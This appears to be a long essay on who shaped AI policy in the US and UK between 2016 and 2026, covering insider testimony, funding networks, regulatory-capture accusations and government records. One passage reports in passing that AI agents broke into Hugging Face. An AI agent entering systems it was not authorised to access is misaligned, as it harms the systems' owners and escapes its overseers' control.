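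### Ben Buchanan in office and afterwards

Two witnesses' accounts may differ because the witnesses could see different things. That explanation matters less when the same witness speaks at two different times, as Buchanan did in long interviews while in office and soon after leaving it.

He is also closer to the 2023 turn than Andreessen is. He joined the White House from Georgetown University in 2021 and was special adviser on AI from June 2023 until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a colleague from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought him in under a scheme in which the home institution usually keeps paying the salary.

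While Ben Buchanan was in office, the Washington think tank CSIS gave him a very friendly introduction in *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance with Ben Buchanan*, promising listeners a discussion of the administration's "biggest AI policy achievements". His June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network had much the same tone. He listed commitments from 15 companies, the executive order and agreements at the G7 and the United Nations. To show that the administration had cared about AI before ChatGPT, he cited its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is mostly about discrimination, privacy and similar harms. He described the AI Safety Institute as a body that would study testing and publish guidance, some of it due the next month.

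In March 2025 Buchanan appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in an episode titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Klein said that Buchanan had approached him. He recommended Buchanan as someone who had been at the centre of government policy and whom no AI company was paying to say that the technology was coming. If the Daily Beast is right about Buchanan's role at Anthropic, the second point went out of date within months. Anyone who plays the episode today would then hear an outdated description of his position, though this doesn't show that he was seeking the work in March.

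Buchanan's account had changed by then. He told Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" and that would arrive only after it had left office. He said it had set up the AI Safety Institute so that the next team could manage the technology. When Klein pressed him on why officials who expected something so large had done so little, he said one could see it coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

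In June 2024 he was already saying that the government shouldn't unduly limit AI's potential, and in March 2025 he was still defending a light touch. It is more credible that he believed this because in June he hadn't needed to answer Andreessen's attacks. The idea of a foundation for the next administration deserves more caution, because it turns a list of separate measures into preparation for one event and also answers the charge that Biden's team did too little.

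There are at least three possible explanations for the change. He may have believed all this in 2023 and felt free to say so only after leaving. He may have learned something, since AI systems improved a lot between the two interviews. Or he may have come to remember earlier work as more far-sighted than it was. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, but a 2023 memo about powerful AI arriving under the next president would.

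Other writers have drawn opposite lessons from the Klein interview. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites it in arguing that the US government had acted as "chief enabler" of American AI companies. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, complained that Klein treated artificial general intelligence as imminent "with too much certainty". The episode's title does claim more than its guest, Buchanan, could support, because he could report what he and his White House colleagues expected, which isn't the same as knowledge.

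### Hindsight bias

The third explanation is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once you know how it turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave students the same short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who had been told that the British won put the chance of a British victory at about 57%, compared with about 34% among students who didn't know the result.

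Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had. They did this even though, unlike a former official, they had no reputation to protect and no responsibility for the events.

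The effect is usually modest, averaging about 0.4 standard deviations in a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, so it doesn't justify dismissing everything a witness says about the past. It mainly affects statements about what people expected. Buchanan's memory that companies signed commitments in July 2023 is fairly reliable, but his memory of how clearly the White House saw the future that year is less so, as is a company executive's memory of having always known that governments would act.

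Andreessen's case is a little different because he was recalling someone else's words. With each retelling, he risks replacing what he heard with what he took it to mean.

### A memoir and the tapes

Historians can occasionally check an insider's account against a recording. In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy and his advisers spent 13 days deciding what to do. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote a memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after Robert's assassination. Few people were better placed to write one, since he had personally taken the president's message to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 27 October.

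In the book, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no bargain over American missiles in Turkey, although the president expects to remove them soon. In fact the Americans had offered to withdraw them if Moscow kept the offer secret. Theodore Sorensen, a Kennedy aide who edited the book, admitted this at a conference in Moscow in 1989. He said that Robert Kennedy's diaries were explicit about the trade, and that "I took it upon myself to edit that out". This was a statement against interest, because Sorensen was confessing that he had misled readers for 20 years.

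The president had also secretly taped many of the meetings. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library, compared the tapes with the memoir and found that Robert Kennedy had been much more hawkish than his book suggests. On the first day he wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify an invasion. On the last Saturday the president kept arguing for a trade over the missiles in Turkey, while most of his advisers resisted.

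A witness can have perfect access and a sound memory and still leave the public with a false account of how a crisis ended. Robert Kennedy recorded the trade in his diaries, but his editor removed it to protect a secret. Hindsight bias can't explain the omission, and a reader in 1969 could not have detected it from the author's tone.

One case can't show how often memoirs are wrong. Historians discuss *Thirteen Days* so often because so much of it turned out to be wrong, and a memoir that matched the tapes would attract less attention. Nor does the case show that Andreessen or Buchanan is mistaken. The tapes also have limits. The president knew he was being recorded, and the tapes don't include his brother's meeting with Dobrynin, for which historians rely on the two men's written reports.

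There is no known recording of Andreessen's meetings. If anyone in the room took notes, they may be among the Biden White House's papers, which the public can start requesting under the Presidential Records Act in January 2030.

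## What do the critics stand to gain, and does it matter?

Until those papers are made public, anyone who doubts the official reasons for the 2023 turn has to rely on grant records, interviews and inference. The doubters have interests too, and Andreessen's investments are the obvious case. But a reporter who uncovers a secret network also gains if readers believe the story, and so does a professor whose subject has lost ministers' attention.

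### The critics and their best arguments

Investigative reporters get their best stories from influence that somebody wanted to hide. A foundation that openly pays for fellowships and gets little in return makes a dull article. But Bordelon's October 2023 investigation for POLITICO found a conflict of interest that would matter even if every fellow was scrupulous. Moskovitz, whose money paid the fellows, had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, so Congress was considering rules for the company with help from staff whose salaries came from one of its investors. An Open Philanthropy official also sat on Anthropic's board, and another, Holden Karnofsky, was married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

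Investors who oppose regulation have more money at stake than any other critics. By February 2026, technology leaders including Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had put $50 million into Leading the Future, a political fund backing candidates who want a single national approach to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the fund plans to spend up to $125 million that year. David Sacks is both an investor and an official, having co-founded a venture capital firm before he joined the Trump White House.

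These critics also have a sound economic argument, which holds whether or not the people who ask for audits are sincere. The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that audits are fixed costs. On a hypothetical $5 million audit, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $5 million would spend all of it. The column also cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years.

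Researchers who study the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, compete with the AI safety movement for grants, press attention and seats at government meetings. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a critical paper, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to write as a member of the existential-risk field, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping beliefs, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but can't properly test "artificial general intelligence" for safety, because nobody has specified what it is. They also trace the seven beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics. That history may explain some attitudes in the movement, but it can't show that a warning about AI is false, since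 a correct idea can have disreputable origins.

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, is more useful to historians. It describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce each other within one community. If this description is right, a hundred alarmed researchers may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgments, which weakens the explanation that evidence drove the 2023 turn. Critics have a community too, and both papers appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday*.

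Partisan outlets and politicians gain readers, donations and votes from having a clear opponent. *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the conservative student publication The Stanford Review, accuses effective altruists of coordinating the calls for an AI slowdown in 2026. The investigation found that Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic ranks second among his campaign contributors. Voters might reasonably want to know that. The rest of the article's case relies heavily on personal ties, such as the fact that one organiser has had an account on an effective altruist forum since 2015. Most people who have worked on AI safety for ten years probably have some such tie, whether or not they coordinated anything, so these ties are very weak evidence of coordination.

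Some people who aren't conservatives also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He has no reason to help Sacks, so his agreement on this point counts for more than another conservative column would.

### Did the companies use the fear, or did others impose it?

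The critics agree that something improper happened but disagree about who did it. Sacks blames a company, Anthropic. On a podcast in May 2025, he said that losing control of AI and losing jobs were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence because it had "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

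*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (Spiked, 2023) presents the movement as the one in control. It claims that billionaires bought respectability for fringe ideologies, that British politicians served someone else's agenda, and that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It borrows the TESCREAL label from Gebru and Torres, who want AI companies to answer for the harm they do, although Spiked dislikes regulation. Gebru and Torres blame the same ideologies for both the race to build general AI and much of the alarm about it, so in their account neither the companies nor the movement had to impose anything on the other.

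Bordelon's article gives two explanations of the 2023 turn. In one, a donor's network steers Congress towards distant dangers. In the other, the largest AI companies benefit when Congress neglects present harms or requires licences that small firms can't get. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told him that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". But Bordelon also reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to adopt it. On this policy, at least, the company explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

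The companies still disagree. While Brockman was funding Leading the Future, Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a rival fund that supports stricter oversight. So any account that begins with what "the AI companies" wanted is probably too broad.

Andreessen's 2023 essay suggested one way to reconcile the different versions. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Sincere campaigners and self-interested companies could have formed a similar coalition over AI. But this explanation only works where both groups wanted the same rule, and Clark and Altman did not want the same rule in 2023.

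Andreessen's side is inconsistent about whether companies should help write the rules. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future. He told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that keeping the industry at arm's length would produce "ignorant policy". Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project argued in the same article that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Sacks says something similar about Anthropic, though Hauser would apply the argument to Andreessen's companies as well.

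### POLITICO on Sunak's advisers

POLITICO published the two best-known investigations of the movement's influence in autumn 2023. Laurie Clarke's, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, appeared on 14 September.

Some of Sunak's advisers were publicly known to take extreme risks seriously. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the government's AI taskforce, had written his essay on "God-like AI" in April. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the summit, had also warned about powerful AI. It is a matter of opinion whether such people gave the summit too narrow a focus. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill acknowledged complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus", but thought Sunak deserved credit for attempting global leadership.

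The word "shaping" in the headline is an inference, and the dates limit what it can explain. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023 and Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, so Hogarth can't have brought about the summit as chair, though he or others may have advised ministers informally before then. The headline is in the present tense, and it describes who was carrying out Sunak's plans in September more convincingly than it explains why he adopted them.

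### POLITICO on the Horizon fellows

Bordelon's investigation followed a month later. It mixes statements of very different kinds, as long newspaper articles usually do.

| Kind of statement | Examples from Bordelon's article |
|---|---|
| Documented fact | Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. It gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, more than $15 million in spring 2023, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million over several years. |
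| Attributed opinion | Raji expected "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University called the fears "speculative science fiction". Tim Stretton, who works for a government watchdog, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. |
| Inference | Fellows "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing AI bills. The network is drawing Congress away from present harms. Leading AI companies stand to benefit. |

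Venkatasubramanian also had a stake, since he co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and saw a rival agenda gaining influence. Bordelon told readers about the Blueprint, so they could take that stake into account.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied to Bordelon that the programme didn't pursue particular policy goals, choose fellows' offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document that Bordelon had found, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy seems to have hoped at first that applicants would be sympathetic, without requiring it.

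Several congressional offices played down the fellows' work on AI. Senator Todd Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", according to his spokesperson. An aide said the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow, who came straight from OpenAI, was helping with his plan for AI licences. Offices have an obvious reason to minimise a fellow's role when a reporter asks, so these answers don't prove that the fellows had no influence. But Bordelon didn't identify a clause that any of them had written.

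Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, also pointed to other nonprofits that pay for congressional fellows. One of them, TechCongress, has placed 140 technology experts, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of its fellows worked for the Speaker of the House and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Another, from a technology think tank, helped a Senate committee draft proposals on funding for small businesses. The comparison makes Horizon look ordinary, but it also makes it harder to argue that fellows merely assist, since TechCongress fellows helped write policy.

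Levine disputed that strict rules would favour large companies. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources, which would help startups. Bordelon wrote that "many AI experts" disagreed, then quoted one, Venkatasubramanian. Levine is right if a rule applies only above a very high threshold, at least until ordinary companies can afford to train models that large. But a licence that every new competitor needed would favour large companies, as critics say.

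Effective altruists who discussed the article online disagreed about its fairness. One complained that Bordelon held critics to a lower standard than defenders. Venkatasubramanian had asked what basis there was for claims about long-term risk, and Bordelon didn't tell readers that the movement had written about this at great length. Another found the points about investments, board seats and marriage entirely reasonable, but suspected that Horizon's dealings with Congress would look no worse than other industries'. A third noted that Bordelon covered other technology lobbies in much the same way.

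Bordelon established who paid the fellows, where they worked and how their donor was connected to AI companies. He was less convincing on secrecy. Venkatasubramanian told him that "it's all kind of hidden", but many of the details about fellows came from Horizon's own website. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's profile of Horizon also named the funder and mentioned the funder's early backing of OpenAI. But Levine wouldn't give the total spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Lawmakers may also not know who pays the fellows they work with, even if a foundation publishes its grants.

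The article's best evidence of deliberate lobbying concerns RAND rather than the fellows. In April 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email's contents and said the proposal wasn't yet final. So someone in the network did try to persuade Congress, but it didn't pass a licensing law.

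RAND may have had more success with the White House. According to the Washington Examiner, its chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed" a major executive action due the following week. He was in a position to know what RAND had sent to the government, but he was also praising his own organisation, and "informed" could describe either a minor contribution or a major one.

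### How one investigation came to look like many

A reader who searches for Horizon now will find several articles that seem to confirm Bordelon's, but most of them repeat it. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, appeared four days after his article. The Daily Caller News Foundation published a conservative version, as did The New American in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in 2025.

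| Retelling | What the writer added | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lazzaro | Figures on lobbying by large technology companies | Open Philanthropy was now acting "covertly" |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | Moskovitz and Tuna's political donations | The network became "left-wing", and a $50 million investment became one of $50 |
| The New American | A comparison with authoritarian governments | A $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety became $5.2 billion, and companies, not a foundation, were now stoking the fear |
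| Washington Examiner | Fellows' work on export controls, newer funding figures and a fresh reply from Horizon | Stretton's 2023 quotation reappeared without any mention of POLITICO |

Only the Washington Examiner added much about Horizon itself. It reported, for example, that nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a left-wing network. A reader who saw Stretton's remark in POLITICO, The New American and the Examiner might think he had criticised Horizon on three occasions, but all three articles contain the same sentences. The Examiner then cited its own Horizon article as earlier reporting in its investigation of the Tarbell Center.

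The Daily Caller News Foundation offers its articles free to other publishers, so a single retelling can appear on many sites. Columns are republished too, as when The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) also appeared on Townhall the same day. Copying will also spread a small error in the column. The column's author writes that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round, but Bordelon had written only that he took part, and Anthropic's announcement named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor.

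One POLITICO reporter may have relied on another. Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. He named no source for this in his text, so readers can't tell whether he checked it himself or took it from Clarke.

Academic citations are harder to interpret. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that philosophers haven't shown that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. His policy history is three sentences long, and two of its three sources are POLITICO articles. One is Clarke's, which he cites for the fact that Sunak convened a summit on existential risks, not for her claim about his advisers. The other is Bordelon's 2024 article about the Future of Life Institute, not the one about Horizon. Thorstad writes that the institute received over $600 million in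 2024, but the money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency donation that POLITICO reported on in 2024.

The mistake doesn't affect Thorstad's philosophical argument. But a later historian could easily cite this peer-reviewed philosophy paper for the date, or count it as scholarly support for Clarke's thesis, which Thorstad never assessed.

### What a motive does to a claim

Sacks could profit from light regulation and still be right that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. Rejecting his charge because of his investments would be a fallacy, since his motive explains why he makes the claim but doesn't show whether it's true.

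His motive does affect how far to trust his word without other evidence, as it does for a hostile unnamed source. If an investor in his position would allege regulatory capture 90% of the time when it was real and 80% of the time when it wasn't (invented figures again), someone who had thought capture 30% likely should raise that only to about 33%. A denial by the accused company would be just as uninformative. But anyone can read the text of a bill, and it is the same whatever the reader has invested in.

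Sacks offered some evidence and some assertion. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together under outside evaluators. Sacks replied in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead without asking for a suspension of antitrust law or a regulator to police their rivals. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

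Refusing to slow down alone doesn't reveal a company's motives. A company that wanted to hold back its competitors would refuse, but so would one that sincerely feared a disaster and expected its rivals to carry on. Sacks also conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab", which weakens his argument because he is judging the companies' motives without knowing what their staff have seen. More usefully, he observed that both companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, so their caution might be a selfish response to a real danger.

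Amodei replied to the first accusation in October 2025 with a statement about "inaccurate claims". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about AI's benefits and harms. Saying so was shrewd politics, but it has no bearing on regulatory capture. Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law requiring more transparency from leading AI companies, is more relevant. Amodei pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush startups would be unlikely to support that exemption, and readers can confirm that the exemption exists without trusting Amodei.

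The exemption is only a partial answer to the critics, though. It doesn't cover Meta, whose freely downloadable models the Townhall columnist considers the real competition. The columnist also noticed that Amodei's 2026 essay contains nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. And Clark's opposition to licences in 2023 is a poor defence of the company's present position if Sacks is right that Amodei now wants a body to test and approve models before release. Anthropic may have changed its mind because the models became more dangerous, or because it became large enough to benefit.

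Other defenders also have interests. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. The disclosure is to his credit, but it doesn't make his praise stronger evidence. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi, who shares the fear of catastrophe, offers an argument that people can check. He says AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, which would be odd if such talk were marketing. If former employees confirm this, it counts against the simplest version of the marketing explanation, though a company could still welcome warnings from its chief executive while discouraging them from other staff.

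Anthropic has not been fully frank about its connections to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term outdated. An effective altruist objected in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* that her husband, Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025. She may honestly reject the label. But by 2025 the connection had become a political liability, so a historian should rely on the funding and employment records and give her description little weight.

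Critics with opposite aims also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, which is a separate charge. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, attacks the company for warning of catastrophe while selling powerful models, and wants fewer restrictions. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, thinks Anthropic employees' fears are genuine and that building AI anyway makes the company "arguably the biggest" offender. Even if both are right about the hypocrisy, the danger could still be real.

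The defenders' financial interests are also growing. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected many AI company employees who care about safety to become very rich when their employers went public, and to spend some of the money on politics. He warned that the few safety groups ready to receive it had "every incentive to guard their turf". Wilcox values Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion at its stock market debut in autumn 2026. Employees who joined the company because AI frightened them may now hold fortunes that depend on its share price, and some will fund the groups that advise Congress on how to regulate it.

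## What do records made at the time show?

Officials who wrote about AI in 2016 had their own interests, but they didn't know what would happen in 2023. Historians can therefore use their papers to test the assumption, common in accounts of the 2023 turn, that governments had neglected catastrophic risk until then.

"Neglect" could mean that officials never considered the danger, decided it could wait, or called it important and then did nothing. Asking whether anyone received money, staff or a legal duty to deal with it helps distinguish these cases, which counting how often officials mentioned it can't do.

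### Three documents from before the turn

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, three months before President Obama left office. The White House report, released six years before ChatGPT, described an intelligence explosion that could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

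The authors concluded that concerns about general AI "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. They agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. They also argued that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies for the time being, which were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused and fund some research on longer-term ones. If they were right, the lack of a separate programme on catastrophe wasn't neglect. Biden's officials evidently thought differently by 2023, since their reporting rule for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations does little to address existing problems such as privacy and road safety.

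In 2016 the council recommended that a subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI, and that companies tell the government about "the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". This was only a request, but Biden's order later made something similar compulsory for companies training the largest models.

Researchers had suggested possible milestones to the council. One was a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn to translate Chinese into French, or write poetry in Russian, much more quickly. Another was a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. GPT-4 could translate between those languages and write poetry in them, but it couldn't do housework. This gives the evidence explanation some support, because officials had published possible warning signs in advance and one of them had arguably appeared by 2023, though it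 doesn't show that anyone in Biden's or Sunak's government remembered the list.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the danger from superhuman AI, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI had some reason to be generous, since it had sent in a submission and the council had cited one of its papers. Still, MIRI feared that AI could cause human extinction, and it evidently didn't feel ignored.

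The council had heard from both sides in 161 responses to a public request for information. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to stop an AI system from resisting interruption. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values. But the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asked them to avoid alarming language about AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the first White House workshops also wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of general AI. Officials who postponed the problem were following most of the experts they consulted.

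The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its *Final Report* in March 2021. According to its preface, Congress had told the commission to study national competitiveness, technological advantage, the military risks of AI, and ethics. Congress had not asked it about human extinction. The report ran to 756 pages, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, and was mostly about China and American power.

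In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, an official summary of NSCAI's seventh chapter, on whether people can trust AI systems, the commissioners wanted the government to be able to fix critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters". The summary doesn't mention general AI, but elsewhere in the full report the commissioners acknowledged that it could be dangerous and called for research on aligning such systems with human values. A reader who opened only the summary might think they had never considered it. The commissioners also wanted only humans to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and proposed talks with China and Russia about military AI escalating a conflict too fast for people to stop it. The commission took catastrophic risk quite seriously, if that includes a nuclear war that AI helps to start.

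Six months later, ministers used stronger language in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). They wrote that they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and that worry about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They also said their "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing systems. They promised to work with defence officials and researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks", and scheduled this work for the long term, meaning 12 months away or more.

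The table compares what these words came with.

| Document | Money | Staff | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | About $1.1 billion of unclassified federal AI research in 2015, with no separate figure for long-term risk | An existing subcommittee would monitor milestones | None for companies; a recommendation on safety engineering addressed professionals and their societies |
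| NSCAI, 2021 | A request for more research on security and robustness | A request for a full-time "Responsible AI" lead in each national-security department | None, because the commission could only recommend |
| UK Government, 2021 | More than £2.3 billion for AI since 2014; the listed items include £250 million for health and £250 million for self-driving vehicles, but nothing labelled as long-term risk | The Office for AI would coordinate assessments of long-term risk, with no staff numbers | No new duty for AI developers |

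The UK list is less revealing than the commission's comments on staff, because it is not exhaustive and some of the university funding may have paid for safety research. The commission reported that in 2021 only the Defense Department had a dedicated lead for responsible AI, and that elsewhere in the security agencies people typically did the job voluntarily and part-time. These employees dealt with AI failures in general, so even fewer can have worked on catastrophic ones.

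A promise in a strategy also doesn't show that anyone kept it. In the same strategy, British ministers promised a white paper on regulation by early 2022, but they didn't publish it until March 2023.

"Neglect" is the wrong word if it means that governments hadn't noticed the danger, but it is more accurate about the money and staff they gave it, at least judging by public documents. In 2016, US officials openly decided that the problem could wait. In 2021, British ministers said it mattered, but outsiders can identify little funding or staff assigned to it.

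The purpose of government funding wasn't always clear. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, mainly to help Britain build and adopt the technology safely. Hogarth took over in June, and by September the government was calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce and emphasising extreme risks. A historian who counted the whole £100 million as a response to catastrophic risk would be attributing the September emphasis to the April announcement.

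### Logs, filings and emails

Strategies contain what governments wanted to announce. Other records can show whom officials met and who was paying whom.

A visitor log can place someone in a building on a particular day. *Elon Musk has only visited the White House once during Biden's term* (Fabian, 2024) uses the logs to report that Musk was in the West Wing on 13 September 2023, almost seven weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI. The White House didn't release the entry until late December, so outsiders couldn't have used it while officials were drafting the order.

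The other details came from people, not the log. An unnamed White House official told Fabian that Musk had discussed AI with senior aides and had not met Biden. A spokeswoman said it was one of many meetings that staff held while Biden developed his AI policy. Musk had also met two of Biden's advisers outside the White House that January to discuss electric vehicles, so that meeting wouldn't appear in the log. These sources give the date and subject of Musk's visit, but not what he asked for or whether anyone agreed, so they don't establish that he influenced the order. A log could likewise confirm that Andreessen visited in May 2024, but not that an official told him to stay out of AI startups.

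British ministers' meeting returns are somewhat more informative. Departments publish them quarterly, with the date, outside organisation and purpose of each meeting. But the purpose may be only a few words long, and in 2023 the returns covered ministers and the most senior officials, not the civil servants who drafted policy. A researcher can use them to confirm that a minister met Google DeepMind, or to count how often ministers met companies compared with charities or universities, but not to establish who persuaded whom.

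US lobbying filings list amounts, issues, the names of lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted. They leave out the names of the officials contacted and what the lobbyists wanted. They can also omit a company's most important advocate. OpenAI reported only $260,000 of federal lobbying for 2023, against $1.76 million for 2024, yet in May 2023 Altman testified to the Senate in favour of licensing AI. Someone who relied on the filings would date OpenAI's push in Washington to 2024. Altman also met Sunak in May 2023, but Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a company's own staff don't appear in it.

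Grant databases are good evidence of when money changed hands and what the donor said it was for. They usually omit rejected applications, which would show what else the donor could have funded. They also omit investments. Open Philanthropy's database lists its grants to Georgetown University but not Moskovitz's personal stake in Anthropic, which made those grants look like a conflict of interest.

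Court records have a different advantage, since witnesses can face prosecution for lying and the other side's lawyers can challenge them. But lawyers ask about what matters to the case. *Musk v. OpenAI* was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the lawyers had little reason to ask who drafted Biden's order.

One email from the case does concern government. In May 2015 Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk and added that it would "aggressively support all regulation". He claimed to favour regulation before OpenAI existed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he first took it up in 2023 to hold back competitors. But he was trying to recruit Musk, who had already called for government oversight of AI, so he had good reason to say this whatever he believed. The email also doesn't show what he asked the White House for in 2023. Confirming Farrow's statement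 that Altman helped with the executive order would take a document from that year, such as a draft with OpenAI's comments on it.

### Who hired Ben Buchanan, and who paid him?

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on papers it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public request government records. The papers concern RAND's Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who later held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022.

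Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at the same Georgetown centre. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than the centre's donors. Donors did pay for the Horizon fellows in POLITICO's account of the same funding network.

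The newspaper's headline was that the documents showed how a "tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy". To get from the payroll to that conclusion, a reader has to accept four claims:

1. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of the Georgetown centre's money, and its main funder, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.
2. Buchanan influenced policy, especially the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of these.
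3. Anthropic wanted the restrictions, and wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 asking it to keep them.
4. Buchanan pushed for the restrictions because of the centre or its donors.

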